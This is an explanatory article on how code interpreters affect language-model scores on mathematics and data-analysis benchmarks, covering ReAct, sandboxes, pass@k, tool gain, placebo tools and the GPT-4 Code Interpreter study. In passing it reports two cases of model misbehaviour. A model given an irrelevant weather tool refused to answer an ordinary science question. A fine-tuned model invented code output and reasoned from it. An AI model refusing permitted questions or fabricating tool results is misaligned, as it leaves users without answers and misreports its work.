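# Evaluating language models with code interpreters on mathematics and data-analysis benchmarks

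## Code interpreters and the benchmarks they are tested on

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can work through a long multiplication this way, but it may get a digit wrong, and an early mistake carries through the rest of the working. A code interpreter runs code that the model writes and returns the output or error message. This lets the model write a short program for the calculation, usually in Python, and continue from the result. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers, to measure how much this helps. Some, such as MATH and MathBench, consist of separate mathematics questions, while others, such as CIBench, consist of data analyses that the model carries out in consecutive steps.

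### One problem through the loop

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) includes a sample problem in which Tom has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles. The solver must find how many different groups of two marbles he can choose.

A rollout, meaning one complete attempt by a model at a problem, might go like this. The model first writes, in ordinary language, that six marbles are few enough to list every pair. It then makes a tool call, a request to run a piece of code:

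```python
marbles = ["R", "G", "B", "Y", "Y", "Y"]
print(len(list(combinations(marbles, 2))))
```

The code fails because it uses the function `combinations` without importing it from Python's `itertools` module. The interpreter returns `NameError: name 'combinations' is not defined`, and this message is added to the model's context, the text from which it predicts what comes next. The model adds the missing line, `from itertools import combinations`, and runs the program again, and it outputs 15.

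Fifteen is wrong, and this time no error message comes with it. The program counted positions in the list, so that red with the first yellow marble and red with the second came out as two separate groups. If the model takes the number at face value, the rollout ends in a wrong answer that a computer calculated flawlessly. If it goes back to the word "identical", it can count distinct pairs instead:

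```python
print(len(set(combinations(marbles, 2))))
```

The output is now 7, which the model gives as its final answer. Counting by hand also gives 7, with six pairs of different colours and one pair of yellows.

*Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter* (2023), a study of an early OpenAI model with a code interpreter, introduced the term "self-debugging" for changing a solution strategy in response to feedback from running code. Both repairs to the marble program fit the term, but the repair is easier when the program produces an error message, because the message points to the fault. When the program returns a plausible but wrong number, the model has to rely on its own reading of the problem to find the mistake.

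### The ReAct protocol

To test many models on many problems, evaluators need a fixed format for this back-and-forth. A common choice is ReAct, short for "reason and act", which alternates thoughts, actions and observations (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). In the marble rollout, the plan to list every pair is a thought, the tool call is an action, and the result, 15, is an observation.

Formally, at step t the model has a context cₜ, made up of its actions and observations so far, and chooses its next action aₜ according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives the probability of each possible action in that context. Ordinarily the actions come from a set A of things that affect the outside world. Yao and colleagues enlarge this set to Â = A ∪ L, where L is the space of all language. A thought is an action âₜ taken from L. It returns no observation, and its only effect is to lengthen the context,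 so that cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ) and the model can draw on the thought in later steps. In a mathematics test with an interpreter, A needs to contain little more than "run this code" and "finish with this answer". *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), a paper on a form of industrial 3D printing, still describes a ReAct step in these terms and gives a tool call as its example of an action.

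The original ReAct experiments tested models on answering questions and checking claims through a simple Wikipedia interface, playing a text-based household game, and shopping on a simulated website, but not on mathematics or code. Yao and colleagues did not train their main model for these tasks. Instead, they put a few worked examples in the prompt, six for the questions and three for the claims, each a sequence of thoughts, actions and observations written by a person. They also limited the model to seven steps for questions and five for claims, because they found that more steps did not help.

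Yao and colleagues read a sample of failed ReAct attempts at the Wikipedia questions and compared them with failures of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning but has no tool. Faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of the ReAct failures and 16% of the chain-of-thought failures. In the ReAct failures, the model often got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. They attributed the difference to ReAct's rigid structure, which gives the model less freedom in how it reasons. A model tested with an interpreter in this format may therefore fail some problems because of the format, even if running code helps it solve others.

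Later work questioned where ReAct's benefits came from. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that performance on planning tasks, including the household game, depended on how closely the worked examples resembled the task, rather than on the interleaving of thought and action or the content of the thoughts. Even substituting synonyms could disrupt the results. These findings don't bear on the accuracy of Python's calculations, but they suggest that "we used ReAct" describes a format and does not explain a score.

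### Sandboxes and sessions

Evaluators run a model's code in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, because on an ordinary computer a careless line could delete files or run forever. How they set up the sandbox becomes part of the test. The time limit determines whether a model can solve a counting problem by brute force, because a search that needs ten minutes fails if the sandbox stops it after thirty seconds and returns a timeout message. Network access determines whether the model could look up an answer. The installed software also matters, since a function that exists in one version of a library may be missing from the next, so *CIBench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the version of each Python module that its interpreter used.

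Another choice is whether the interpreter keeps its state between tool calls. In a stateful session, variables, imports and loaded data persist from one call to the next. The last piece of marble code is a single line that works only because the list `marbles` and the imported function are still there from the previous call. In a stateless set-up, every call starts from nothing, so the same line would produce another `NameError` and the model would have to send the whole program again. That means repeating two or three lines for a competition problem, but for a data analysis it could mean loading a large table, cleaning it and refitting a statistical model for each new question. The risk of persistence is that a variable the model overwrites by mistake stays wrong until the model corrects it.

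CIBench relies on stateful sessions throughout. It contains 234 data-science tasks with more than 1,900 questions in total. The tasks are laid out like a Jupyter notebook, a document in which pieces of code share one running session and show their output beneath them. The questions within a task build on one another, so a model may need a table that it prepared several steps earlier.

### MATH and MathBench

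The MATH benchmark contains 12,500 problems that Hendrycks and colleagues collected from American high-school competitions, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, intermediate algebra, and precalculus. Each has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, which reflects how hard people find it relative to other problems in the same subject. The first problems in a contest for younger pupils are often level 1, while problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a qualifying round for the national olympiad, are level 5. Diagrams are written in Asymptote, a text-based drawing language, so a model that cannot process images can still attempt the geometry problems.

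Every problem has one final answer, which is boxed in the reference solution. A program finds the box in the model's output and compares its contents with the reference answer, giving no credit for working or code. To make this workable, Hendrycks and colleagues set conventions for writing answers, such as simplified fractions for probabilities and decreasing order of degree for polynomials. The program also ignores spaces, accepts an answer with or without its units, treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same, and allows the factors of a polynomial in any order.

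This scoring rule can penalise a model that uses an interpreter. Another printed problem is to find the product of the real parts of the two solutions of x² + 2x = i, and the reference answer is (1 − √2)/2. A short numerical program returns roughly −0.2071, which is correct to four decimal places but does not match the boxed expression. The model must recognise the closed form from the decimal or use a library for exact symbolic computation.

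Hendrycks and colleagues also gave six university students 20 of the test problems each, with an hour to work and no calculating aids. A participant who disliked mathematics solved 8. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 and missed the other two only through small arithmetic errors. The sample is too small for more than a rough comparison, but an interpreter should remove errors like the medallist's. It would be less help to the participant who solved 8, because someone who does not see how to start a problem cannot write a program to solve it.

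Many evaluators now use MATH-500, a representative selection of 500 MATH test problems. It is cheaper to run than the full test set, but each problem changes the score by 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.02. MATH-500 is still used five years after the original dataset was released. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 recent models and kept only benchmarks with results for at least eight models. MATH-500 met this threshold and is one of five inexpensive benchmarks they use to estimate a model's scores on the rest.

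MathBench covers a wider range of schooling, with five stages that run from basic arithmetic through primary, middle and high school to college. All stages above arithmetic have questions in both Chinese and English, according to the project's description as reproduced on the software index Ecosyste.ms. The benchmark includes both theory questions, which test knowledge of concepts and theorems, and application problems. This division is useful for studying interpreters because code is likely to help much more with an application problem that ends in a calculation than with a question about which statement of a theorem is correct.

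MathBench has both open-ended and multiple-choice questions. It mainly scores the multiple-choice questions by circular evaluation, in which the model answers the same question several times with the options in a different order and earns credit only if it is correct every time. This is meant to keep lucky guesses and a bias toward one option position, such as B, from counting as knowledge. With four options and four orderings, a model that guessed at random would get credit for about one question in 256, compared with one in four under ordinary scoring. Circular-evaluation scores are therefore not comparable with plain accuracy on another multiple-choice test, or even on MathBench itself.

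The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), which introduced a family of openly released Chinese models, includes an early test on MathBench with a code interpreter, using the ReAct protocol. It describes the benchmark as 3,709 questions spanning "primary to high school levels", but that total covers all five stages, including 300 arithmetic questions and 932 at college level. Without those, 2,477 remain. Since the report gives no smaller figure for the interpreter runs, the developers most likely tested the whole benchmark and described it loosely. If so, the description makes the test sound easier than it was.

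### What a score counts

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of problems that a model answers correctly. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same model can solve a problem on one rollout and fail it on the next. Evaluators therefore often run k rollouts per problem and report avg@k, the average accuracy over the k rollouts, or pass@k, the share of problems that the model solves in at least one of them.

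Suppose a model attempts two problems four times each, and gets the first right every time and the second right once. Five of its eight rollouts are correct, so avg@4 is 62.5%, but it solved both problems at least once, so pass@4 is 100%. The gap widens as k grows, because a model that solves a problem with probability p on each independent rollout has a 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ chance of solving it at least once. For p = 0.2 and k = 16, this is about 97%. *ScalePRM* (2025), a paper on training models to check mathematical reasoning, includes a chart of average pass@16 over MATH-500 and two years of AIME problems. A reader who mistook these values for ordinary accuracy would think the models were far more reliable than they were.

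The appropriate measure depends on the use. Avg@k suits someone who asks a question once, while pass@k is informative when something else, such as a proof checker, can pick out the correct attempt. An interpreter may not affect both measures equally. If it mainly prevents occasional slips on problems that the model already solves three times out of four, avg@4 rises and pass@4 stays the same.

Much of what a model writes before its answer now results from training rather than prompting. A reasoning model is trained to write long intermediate reasoning before it answers. This would have seemed unpromising for MATH in 2021, when Hendrycks and colleagues found that their models did worse when writing out a solution first than when answering straight away. A reasoning model can use its intermediate reasoning to carry out and recheck calculations in words, which is part of the work that an interpreter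 would otherwise do.

A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. It supplies the prompt and the format for tool calls, sets limits on time and length, controls whether the model can retry after a failed attempt, and scores the answer. Published scores rarely come from the same harness. Zeng and Papailiopoulos caution that the scores in their collection may differ in prompting, reasoning effort, sampling temperature (which controls the randomness of the output), harness and benchmark version. They also record tool use for each score, because a model may be able to run code in one test and not in another, even on the same benchmark.

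## How the gain from a code interpreter is defined and measured

The tool gain is a model's score with the interpreter available minus its score without it:

G = A(with tool) − A(without tool)

The tool gain is a model's accuracy with the code interpreter minus its accuracy on the same problems without it. A model that solves 70% of the problems with Python and 66% without it has a tool gain of 4 percentage points. The gain is negative if the tool or its accompanying instructions cause more errors than they prevent.

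People use "gain from a code interpreter" for three different comparisons of scores. Some compare one model with the tool switched on and off, as the definition requires. Others compare a model trained to use tools with the same model before that training, or one company's tool-equipped product with another company's model without tools. The resulting gains can differ severalfold.

### Trained models and rival products

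*Self-Evolve With a Reference* (Liao, Zhao and Cao, 2026) trained small open models on practice problems written by a second copy of the same model, with Python available throughout. Before training, one of them, Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged 42.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks without the tool and 44.0% with it, a tool gain of 1.4 points. After training, it averaged 55.2% with the tool. That is 12.6 points above the original model's score without the tool, a difference nine times the tool gain.

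Much of that larger figure may come from training rather than from Python. Liao and colleagues also list versions of the same model that were trained with other methods, without any tool in training or testing. The best of these averages 50.9%, which is 8.3 points above the starting model. Their main results don't include a score for their own trained model without the tool, so readers can't tell from them how much of the 12.6 points came from training and how much from the tool. They warn that their comparison across methods is not "a controlled ablation of tool access", meaning an experiment that removes only the tool to measure its contribution. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do report that score for a model of similar size in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*. With Python, their trained model averages 14.0 points more than the untrained model without Python, but only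 10.5 more than the same trained model without it.

Comparisons between products are even harder to interpret, as a dispute in early 2025 showed. On 2 February OpenAI released deep research, an agent that spends 5 to 30 minutes searching the web and then writes a report. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) gave its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of more than 3,000 expert-level questions in over 100 subjects, as 26.6%. The same table listed OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini at 9.1% and 13.0%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at 9.4%. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that deep research had used web browsing and Python. Critics objected that most of the difference might come from tools the other models didn't have. Defenders replied that many of those models couldn't use tools, and that a score for deep research without tools would be misleading because OpenAI had trained it to rely on them.

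The defenders had a point if the question was which product answered more of the test, but the table could not show what the tools added because its rows differed in too many other ways. Deep research ran on a version of o3, a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released, with extra training on browsing tasks. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were scored only on the text-only questions, while deep research was scored on the full set. Deep research also had both browsing and Python, so even a perfect estimate of what the tools added would not have isolated the effect of the code interpreter.

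Figures for a single model with and without tools appeared in April, when OpenAI released o3. The technology site Beebom listed o3's score on the same test as 20.32% without tools and 24.9% with them, a gain of 4.6 points. For the smaller o4-mini, AiNews gave 14.28% without tools and 17.70% with Python and browsing, a gain of 3.4 points. Deep research had scored 13.6 points higher than o3-mini. Without tools, o3 scored 7 points higher than o3-mini, so about half of deep research's lead probably came from the stronger model. Deep research may have gained more from its tools than o3 did because it had more training in browsing.

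By then OpenAI was labelling such results more carefully. When it announced that o4-mini had scored 99.5% and o3 98.4% on the 2025 AIME with Python, it added that these results "should not be compared to the performance of models without tool access" (OpenAI, 2025). The argument arose again over Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, the research group Epoch AI called some of xAI's charts misleading and argued that AIME and HMMT, another student competition, should not have had a Python setting because people are meant to take them by hand. This is a good reason not to compare a score with Python to a human score, but researchers can still use the same problems to measure what Python adds to a model.

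### A paired example

Judging the gain takes more than two totals, even when one model attempts one set of problems. Suppose a model solves 400 of 500 problems without the interpreter and 410 with it. Accuracy rises from 80% to 82%, a tool gain of 2 percentage points. Those totals would result if the model solved 25 problems only with the interpreter, 15 only without it, and 385 both ways, and failed 75 both ways.

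McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, ignores those 460 unchanged problems, because they carry no information about which condition is better. If the interpreter made no difference, each of the 40 changed problems would be as likely to be a rescue as a break, like the toss of a fair coin. With b rescues and c breaks, the test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (25 − 15)² / 40 = 2.5

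Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and a value of at least 2.5 about 11% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from roughly −0.5 to 4.5 points.

The same 2-point gain would be much stronger evidence if the interpreter had rescued 12 problems and broken 2. The totals could still have been 400 and 410, but the statistic would be 100/14, or about 7.1. Readers cannot distinguish these cases if a publisher gives only "80%" and "82%". Treating the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of problems gives an interval about twice as wide as the paired one in the earlier case, because differences in difficulty between problems no longer cancel out.

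A rescue also doesn't prove that code helped on that problem, since two runs without any tool would differ in which problems they solve too.

Many answers can change in both directions even when the overall score changes little. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 short questions that they could answer from memory, while offering a tool that was related to the subject but didn't help answer the question. They then repeated the questions in conversations where the model had already used the tool once. The score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 59.4% to 56.0%, a net loss of 17 answers. Among the questions it had answered correctly with no tool available, it lost 81 answers and recovered 64. McNemar's statistic for those counts is only 2.0, although the outcome changed on 145 questions.

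### Access and use

Tool gain measures the effect of access to a code interpreter, which means that the harness lets the model run code. The evaluator controls access, but the model usually decides on each problem whether to run code, which is called use.

Measuring the tool gain requires a separate run without the tool. Within a single tool-enabled run, comparing the rollouts that called code with those that did not is biased if the model calls code on harder problems. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy problems and 50 hard ones. Without the interpreter, a model solves 45 of the easy problems and 10 of the hard ones. With it, the model runs code on every hard problem and on no easy one, and solves 45 and 20. Accuracy rises from 55% to 65%, so the tool gain is 10 points. But in the tool-enabled run, the rollouts with code are right 40% of the time and those without it 90%, which makes it look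 as if code lowers accuracy by 50 points.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, write the relationship as

accuracy = a⁰ + c(a¹ − a⁰)

where c is the share of rollouts with at least one call, and a¹ and a⁰ are the accuracies of the rollouts with and without a call. In the example, 0.9 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.9) gives the correct total of 0.65. But a¹ and a⁰ come from different rollouts, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski point out that their difference "is not the causal effect of a call". Estimating that effect would take the model's 20% accuracy on the hard problems without code, which only a run without the tool can supply.

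Liao and colleagues gave one fixed model four successive sets of generated tasks. Between the earliest and the latest set, the model's average number of code calls rose from 1.32 to 2.87 per rollout, while the share of rollouts that matched its most common answer fell from 71.8% to 39.4%. They caution that this agreement rate does not directly measure difficulty or correctness. Still, anyone who pooled these tasks could mistake frequent calls for a cause of the disagreement. The bias would be in the opposite direction for a model that calls code mainly on problems that are easy to program.

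A fairer way to study tool use is to change how often a model calls the tool while keeping the tasks the same. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) compares a default prompt with one that asks for few calls. The small model Qwen3-4B lost 17.3 points of accuracy on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones for each call removed per task. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B lost only 0.5 points per call removed on hard tasks and improved slightly on easy ones. The benefit of a call therefore depends on both the task and the model.

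How often a model calls a tool is a poor guide to how much it gains from the tool. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a model that reads images, each with a zoom tool and Python. The versions first learned from worked examples with different numbers of tool calls, then all went through the same further training. Their final scores with tools were between 66.2% and 67.7%. The version that used tools in 75% of rollouts scored 0.02 points higher with them than without. Another version used tools in only 5% of rollouts and scored 2.7 points lower with them than without.

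Some tool calls have little chance of helping. Cheng and colleagues show a rollout in which Qwen3-30B-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba, counted arrangements by reasoning in words and got 2420/32, or 75.625, which must be wrong because a count is a whole number. The model then made its only tool call, running a program that repeated its faulty assumptions and rounded the result down to 75, when the correct answer was 88.

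### When offering a tool changes the score

Offering a model a tool can affect its score even if it never calls the tool. Cheng and colleagues tested untrained Qwen3 models with and without access to Python on BeyondAIME, a set of competition problems meant to be harder than AIME. Offering Python lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-Thinking from 66.0% to 58.0%, although the model made an average of 0.00 calls per rollout. The accuracy of the smaller Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 54.3% to 50.3%, with an average of 0.07 calls per rollout.

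Faulty code cannot explain the larger model's drop. Its average number of calls per rollout rounds to 0.00, so it made at most two calls over 400 rollouts, yet it gave 32 fewer correct answers. The smaller model made about 28 calls and gave 16 fewer correct answers, so bad calls could account for its loss. In a test of this size, random variation between rollouts could also produce the smaller model's 4-point drop, but it would rarely produce the larger model's 8-point drop. The most likely cause of the larger model's drop is the prompt that offered the tool. Cheng and colleagues infer that such prompts easily disrupt these models' reasoning, but the scores alone do not show how.

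Paturi and colleagues found a more extreme version of this effect. Across six models, accuracy fell from 98.2% with no tool to 63.5% when an unnecessary tool was available. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called the tool in fewer than 8% of trials, yet its score dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%. When given a weather tool, it no longer named the anemometer as the instrument that measures wind speed and instead replied that it could only provide weather information. Two models' scores barely changed. A Python interpreter has a broader purpose, so models should be less likely to treat it as a limit on what they may answer, and losses this large are unlikely on mathematics tests with Python.

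Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used a placebo to separate the effect of offering a tool from the effect of its answers. In one condition, models could call a calculator and an equation solver. In the other, they saw the same descriptions and followed the same procedure, but every call returned "no information". Both conditions used 336 problems from MATH-500 with plain numerical answers. The placebo score minus the ordinary reasoning score gives the effect of the procedure, and the working-tool score minus the placebo score gives the effect of the information. The two effects add up to the tool gain.

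| Model | No tools (%) | Placebo tools (%) | Working tools (%) | Effect of procedure | Effect of information | Tool gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 82 | 79 | 82 | −3 | +3 | 0 |
| Phi-4 | 84 | 76 | 76 | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 20 | 30 | −36 | +10 | −26 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85 | 84 | 86 | −1 | +2 | +1 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 77 | 65 | 68 | −12 | +3 | −9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80 | 65 | 64 | −15 | −1 | −16 |

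The tools' answers raised Llama-3.1-8B's score, but the procedure for getting them lowered it by more than three times as much. Someone who saw only the overall loss of 26 points might conclude that the calculator was useless. The separation of these two effects is approximate because a placebo can also lower scores: some models kept calling the empty tools until they ran out of calls. The results are a poor guide to how much Python would help a current reasoning model, because the models tested were fairly small and worked without long reasoning, and a calculator can do much less than an interpreter. Evaluators could still use the same design to test a current reasoning model with Python.

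### A baseline that training has lowered

Switching the tool off can give a misleading baseline for a model that has learned to depend on it. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking on solutions that a stronger model had written using Python. When all the examples used the tool, the model's accuracy on BeyondAIME without the tool fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. It also hit the length limit before finishing 44% of its answers, which the original model never did.

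One failed rollout suggests why. With no sandbox available, the model still wrote a Python program, made up its output and reasoned from that output as if it were evidence. After several rounds, it wrote nearly identical lines of code more than 1,500 times, until it reached the limit of 81,920 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

Mixing in examples solved without a tool repaired much of the damage. The combined results on BeyondAIME show how strongly the choice of examples affects the apparent gain:

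| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Without tool (%) | With tool (%) | Tool gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.3 | 50.3 | −4.0 |
| After tool-using examples only | 34.1 | 53.5 | +19.4 |
| After mixed examples | 49.0 | 53.0 | +4.0 |

The two fine-tuned models are almost equally accurate with Python, but one has a tool gain nearly five times as large as the other's. Most of that 19.4-point gain arises because fine-tuning sharply lowered the model's score without Python. Even with Python, it scores slightly lower than the original model does without it. The gain in each row correctly measures how much that model depends on Python, but showing that training with tools made it better at mathematics also requires the original model's scores.

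### Conditions for a matched comparison

In a matched comparison, the same version of a model attempts the same problems under the same limits, and only access to the tool differs. Both scores must include every problem, even those the model answers without calling the tool and those on which it runs out of time or tokens. The number of attempts per problem, the sampling settings and the rules for marking answers must also match. In their main tests, Cheng and colleagues gave each model eight attempts per problem and a maximum response length of 80,000 tokens in both conditions. The tool-enabled runs also allowed up to 128 calls in a stateful session.

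The model's other tools must also be the same with and without the interpreter. If a model can search the web only when it can run Python, the difference in scores measures the combined effect of both tools. The prompts should match except for what the model needs to know to use the interpreter. This difference is hard to remove because telling a model about Python and then withholding it could encourage it to invent outputs. A placebo condition can estimate how much of the gain or loss comes from being offered a tool and following the procedure for calling it.

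For a model trained to use tools, evaluators should report scores for both the original and the trained model, each with and without the interpreter. They should also publish the share of rollouts that called the tool and the result for each problem, so that readers can count rescues and breaks. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski recommend reporting how often models hit a token or call limit and how often the harness rejected a call, since a model that ran out of calls needs a different fix from one that reasoned badly.

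## What running code added on MATH and MathBench in 2023 and 2024

In late 2022, two groups of researchers proposed the first methods for combining language models with Python, program-aided language models (PAL) and Program of Thoughts. In both, the model writes one program, the computer runs it, and the output becomes the answer without the model reading it. Under either method, the marble rollout would have ended at the missing import, and with the import in place the answer would have been 15.

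*ToRA* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) compares two OpenAI models' scores using PAL with their scores when reasoning in words. Besides MATH, its benchmarks include GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems; GSM-Hard, which puts much larger numbers into such problems; and SVAMP, whose problems take only one or two operations.

| Benchmark | GPT-4, words (%) | GPT-4, program (%) | ChatGPT, words (%) | ChatGPT, program (%) |
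|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SVAMP | 93.1 | 94.8 | 83.0 | 77.8 |
| GSM8K | 92.0 | 94.2 | 80.8 | 78.6 |
| GSM-Hard | 64.7 | 77.6 | 55.9 | 67.6 |
| MATH | 42.5 | 51.8 | 35.5 | 38.7 |

Programs raised both models' scores by more than 11 points on GSM-Hard, where the arithmetic is heavy. On the two easiest sets, ChatGPT did worse with programs. It could already do most of the arithmetic in those sets, and translating the word problems into code probably introduced new errors.

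### Four instructions for one system

In July 2023, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users Code Interpreter, which let GPT-4 run Python, read the output and run more code. A month later, Aojun Zhou, Ke Wang and colleagues published *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*. They tested the system on the MATH problems with four prompts that allowed different amounts of code.

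| Instruction | Code runs per problem | Accuracy on MATH (%) | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Use no code | almost none | 60.80 | |
| Use code only once | about one | 67.58 | +6.78 |
| No restriction | more than one | 69.69 | +2.11 |
| Use code throughout, then check the answer with code | the most | 73.54 | +3.85 |

The largest gain, reported as 6.9 points in the first version of the paper, came from the first block of code. On a test of 5,000 problems, chance alone can put two scores in this range about 1.8 points apart. The gain from lifting the one-block limit is only just larger than that, while the other two gains are well above it.

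One of the printed examples shows how a second or third run can help. The problem is to solve 3²ˣ + 19 = 10ˣ, and the answer is x = 2, since 81 + 19 = 100. Under the no-code instruction, the model replied that people usually solve such equations numerically and offered to describe a method. Limited to one code block, it ran a numerical solver, got 1.0018 and answered 1.00. This is wrong, because the left side is then about 28 and the right side about 10, but the model had no run left to check it. With no restriction, its first attempt returned 0. The model substituted 0 into the equation, got 20 on one side and 1 on the other, then gave the solver a different starting point and got 2.

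In another example, code is a less convincing explanation for the improvement. The task is to find the smallest possible sum of two positive integers whose greatest common divisor is 6 and least common multiple is 126. All three attempts correctly started from the product of the two numbers, 6 × 126 = 756. Without code, the model listed factor pairs by hand and chose 21 and 36, whose greatest common divisor is 3. With one code block, it searched every factor pair and returned the one with the smallest sum, 27 and 28, whose greatest common divisor is 1. With free use of code, it first wrote that both numbers must be multiples of 6, searched on that basis, and found the right answer, 18 + 42 = 60.

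The last two attempts differed by a sentence of reasoning, which the model could also have written before its single code block. Even the successful program was faulty, because it required only the smaller number to be a multiple of 6. It therefore kept the pair 12 and 63, but this didn't change the answer because their sum was too large.

### The 27.5-point headline

Zhou and colleagues present their result as a 27.5-point improvement over GPT-4, from 42.2% to 69.7%. The size of that improvement depends heavily on which baseline is used, and their results include several possible ones.

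| Score without code | Accuracy on MATH (%) | Gap to 69.7% |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4, as used in the headline | 42.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4 with worked examples of long chain-of-thought reasoning | 50.4 | 19.3 |
| GPT-4 with its earlier answers fed back as hints | 53.9 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4 Code Interpreter, told to use no code | 60.8 | 8.9 |

The last row is the closest to a matched comparison, because the system, the problems and the researchers' procedure were the same. It shows a gain of 8.9 points, about a third of the headline figure. Running code can't account for the other 18.6 points, which are the difference between two scores that both came from reasoning in words. Code Interpreter may have used a newer version of GPT-4, and the 42.2% came from a different test set-up.

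The 8.9-point gain from the tool is an estimate and could be too high or too low. Zhou and colleagues told the model not to use code but left the tool switched on. The model occasionally ran code anyway, mostly on very hard problems, which would make the gain look too small. The estimate could also be too high, because a model that OpenAI had prepared to use Python may give up too soon when told not to use it, as it did on the equation above.

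### Checking an answer with code

Under the fourth instruction, the model must verify its answer by running more code. If the verdict is "True", the model gives its answer. If it is "False", the model is meant to revise the solution and check again. If the model can't find a way to check, the verdict is "Uncertain" and the answer stands.

For example, one problem asks for the smallest positive integer x such that 100,000,000/x⁴ is less than 1. The model calculated the fourth root of 100,000,000, which is 100, and without a check it answered 100. With the check, it substituted 100 into the inequality, and Python returned `False` because the fraction equals 1. The model then tried 101, which passed.

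To test whether the code mattered or only the act of checking, Zhou and colleagues also had the model check its answers in words. Accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 69.7% without any check, a difference well within the range of chance. The failures they print suggest why. In one problem, the model had to add up 4n³ + 6n² + 4n + 1 for n from 8 to 23. It used a wrong formula and got 302,064. When checking, it wrote that it couldn't do the sum by hand, but it still called the method sound and marked the answer "True". Each term equals (n + 1)⁴ − n⁴, so the intermediate powers cancel and the total is 24⁴ − 8⁴ = 327,680. One line of Python adding the sixteen terms would have exposed the error.

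The benefit of checking by code varied a great deal between subjects:

| Subject | No check (%) | Check in words (%) | Check by code (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number theory | 77.2 | 79.9 | 85.6 |
| Counting and probability | 70.6 | 72.5 | 77.3 |
| Intermediate algebra | 50.1 | 52.6 | 56.6 |
| Algebra | 83.6 | 82.6 | 86.9 |
| Precalculus | 51.5 | 48.7 | 53.9 |
| Geometry | 53.4 | 50.8 | 54.0 |
| Prealgebra | 86.3 | 83.1 | 86.5 |

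Number theory gained 8.4 points. Its problems often state conditions that a program can test directly, such as a remainder or a common divisor. In a sample of 50 solutions, about half of the checks substituted the answer back into the problem. Prealgebra had little room to improve. Geometry had plenty of room but gained only 0.6 points, or about three problems. Zhou and colleagues suggest that geometry often requires a model to work with images as well as text. A check by code also relies on the model's reading of the figure, so if the model has put a point on the wrong side of a line, the check is likely to repeat the mistake and accept the wrong answer.

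Across five sampled solutions per problem, 95.9% of the answers that the model's check marked "True" were correct. Zhou and colleagues infer that accuracy could rise a lot if more solutions passed the check, but this doesn't follow, because the answers that pass are likely to come from easier problems. A "False" verdict was less informative, because about a fifth of the correct answers that received a definite verdict were marked "False". The model also didn't always act on a "False" verdict. In a problem about the angle between two lines in space, it answered 60° instead of 120°, and when its check returned `False`, it dismissed the check as wrong and kept 60°.

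The 3.85-point gain from the fourth instruction may not be due to checking alone. In the 2024 version of the paper, the instruction also includes using code "even in every sub-step", which changes how the model solves the problem. The August 2023 version has a shorter instruction without those words but reports the same score. A cleaner experiment would have added only a request to check.

### Sixteen samples and a weighted vote

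The best-known number from the paper is 84.3% on MATH. To get it, Zhou and colleagues had the model solve each problem 16 times and then combined the answers by a vote. In an ordinary majority vote every solution counts the same. Theirs gives more weight to solutions that passed their own check:

Score(a) = w_T · n_T(a) + w_U · n_U(a) + w_F · n_F(a)

Here n_T(a), n_U(a) and n_F(a) are the numbers of solutions that gave answer a with the verdicts "True", "Uncertain" and "False", which have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2. The final answer is the one with the highest score.

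Their example asks for the 39th decimal digit of 1/19 and uses ten solutions. Four of them answer 2, three with the verdict "True" and one "Uncertain". Six answer 5, one "True", one "Uncertain" and four "False". A simple majority would choose 5. The weighted scores are

- for 2: 3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5
- for 5: 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.2 = 2.3

so the vote goes to 2, which is correct. The digits of 1/19 repeat every 18 places, which makes the 39th digit the same as the third.

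The 2024 version of the paper includes the scores needed to separate the parts of the improvement:

| Method | Solutions per problem | Accuracy on MATH (%) | Change from the row above |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Free use of code | 1 | 69.69 | |
| Free use of code, majority vote | 16 | 79.88 | +10.19 |
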